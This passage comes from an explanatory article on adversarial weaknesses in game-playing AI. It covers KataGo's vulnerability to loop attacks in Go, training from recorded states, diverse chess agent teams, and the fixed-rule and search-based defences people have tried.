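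In the versions without walking, all the agents reached similarly low exploitability. With 10-step walks, Goofspiel agents that always started from the beginning stopped improving at an exploitability of about 4 to 6. With 20-step walks, they stayed at about 6 and learned nothing useful. Agents that started half or all of their games from recorded states continued to improve in both card games. In Goofspiel, starting every game from a recorded state worked better than starting half that way, probably because the agents learned little from games that began normally, which mostly ended in forfeits.

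Starting training games from recorded states can also teach the wrong strategy if players hide information from each other. Lanier and colleagues built a game in which the second player acts without seeing the first player's choice. In the recorded games, the first player chose at random. If every training game starts after that choice, the second player learns to treat all choices as equally likely, even though a real opponent may strongly prefer one. Agents trained this way had an exploitability above 0.7 even without any walking, compared with nearly zero for agents that started normally.

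The researchers largely corrected this by starting half the games normally and adding an input indicating which kind of start the game had. The network can then learn a separate strategy for normal games while still using what it learned about walking in the other games. For the final test, they set the input to indicate a normal start.

Players in chess and Go can see the whole board, so this bias wouldn't arise there. The harder problem would be finding game records that contain the right situations. Large loops are rare in human games of Go too, so a random sample of human positions would contain few of them.

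A similar approach seems to have helped KataGo on small boards. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network trained for several months on 9×9 games that started from many different positions sampled from various datasets. It is much stronger on that board than the main run's networks. Wu tells Go Magic that the positions included many KataGo had previously misjudged, but that the new network's evaluations were still questionable in many lines. The months of training on a single board size may also explain much of the improvement.

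### Teams and leagues

Training several agents that play differently also widens experience. Zahavy and colleagues did this in chess with a single network that can act as any of ten players, depending on an extra input. Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine also receive a reward for putting their pieces on different squares than their teammates do.

Let $\psi_i$ describe the average board in player $i$'s games, including how often each piece stands on each square. Let $\psi_j$ be the same description for the teammate most similar to player $i$, and let $D$ be the distance between the two. In a position whose board has features $\phi$, player $i$'s extra reward is

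$$\left(1-\left(\frac{D}{\ell}\right)^3\right)\phi\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j),$$

where $\ell$ is the amount of difference the researchers want. While $D$ is smaller than $\ell$, the player gains from positions that are more typical of its own games than of its teammate's. At $D=\ell$ the reward disappears, and beyond that it changes sign and draws the two players together again. This keeps players from making bad moves merely to be different.

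In total, the team trained on as many games as a single AlphaZero agent. In matches against that agent from 74 openings, player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger and the team was about 50 points stronger. However, Zahavy and colleagues chose the team's player for each opening based on how each player had done in hundreds of other games from that opening. The 50-point advantage therefore reflects the value of knowing which player suits a familiar opening, and there would be no such record for a position the team had never met.

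Puzzles test unfamiliar positions more directly. On each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and a rule based on their value estimates picked one player's answer. With the full training and 100 million simulations, the team solved 9.16% more puzzles than player 0 in a set of 200 collected by computer chess enthusiasts. It did no better than player 0 on the Challenge set and slightly worse on the Penrose set, though that difference was smaller than the statistical error. Often at least one player had found the solution, but the rule picked another player's answer.

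Running ten searches also takes ten times as much computation as running one. In another set of puzzles, Zahavy and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving player 0 as many separate searches as the team had players. The diverse team still solved more puzzles, so its advantage came partly from variety and not just from extra attempts.

A group of agents can also include some that train to beat the others, which would automate rounds of attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues see promise in methods that maintain a population of strategies, citing the work on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, as an example. They suggest that another such method, PSRO, might discover strategies like the loop attack and train agents to resist them, but they didn't test this in Go.

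Such a group could protect KataGo from loops only if one of its members found the loop attack. Wang and colleagues' adversary found it using a search designed to exploit KataGo's replies, after the researchers had blocked the easier passing trick. An agent rewarded for beating the whole group at ordinary Go might never find it. PSRO was also one of the opponent-selection methods that gave no clear advantage on the chess puzzles.

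### Fixed rules and defences during play

Some mistakes can be fixed without further training because a programmer can describe exactly when they occur. The rule that limited when KataGo could pass stopped the passing attack completely, although it also created the weakness in seki. Chess programmers have written similar code for positions that engines misjudge. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Crystal, a program derived from Stockfish, includes code for detecting fortresses.

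A rule for loops would be much harder to write. A program can easily detect that stones form a loop, but whether the loop needs saving depends on the eyes and liberties of several groups and on who wins the capturing races between them. Preventing KataGo from building loops would exclude many good moves.

A program might instead detect during play that it has reached an unfamiliar position, and then search for longer. Its estimate of its winning chances would be a poor warning, since KataGo's estimate was above 99% for most of the games it lost to the loop adversary. Longer searches do help, but Tseng and colleagues found that the defended networks needed more extra search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves.

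Another proposed defence is to keep updating KataGo while an adversary is learning to exploit it, so that the adversary no longer faces a fixed victim that repeats its mistakes. This remains untested, and it would do little against a person who has already learned an attack elsewhere and needs to win only one game.

### KataGo's weakness today

In an undated interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but that the general problem remains unsolved. The interview probably took place in 2024 or later, because the host says the research on loops came out "a year or two ago".

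Wu expects some exceptions to persist, because loops occur in too many combinations for added examples to cover them all. His assessment is consistent with the attacks on the newer networks, because an adversary looks for the exceptions.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. KataGo had just begun to release larger networks, but testing those would have required extra programming. KataGo has since added support for training transformers, experimentally in version 1.16.5 and officially in July 2026, but the new networks' ratings are weak evidence of how they handle loops. A new adversary would be a better test. Training the one that beat the May 2024 network started from an existing loop adversary and took another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computation used to train that network.
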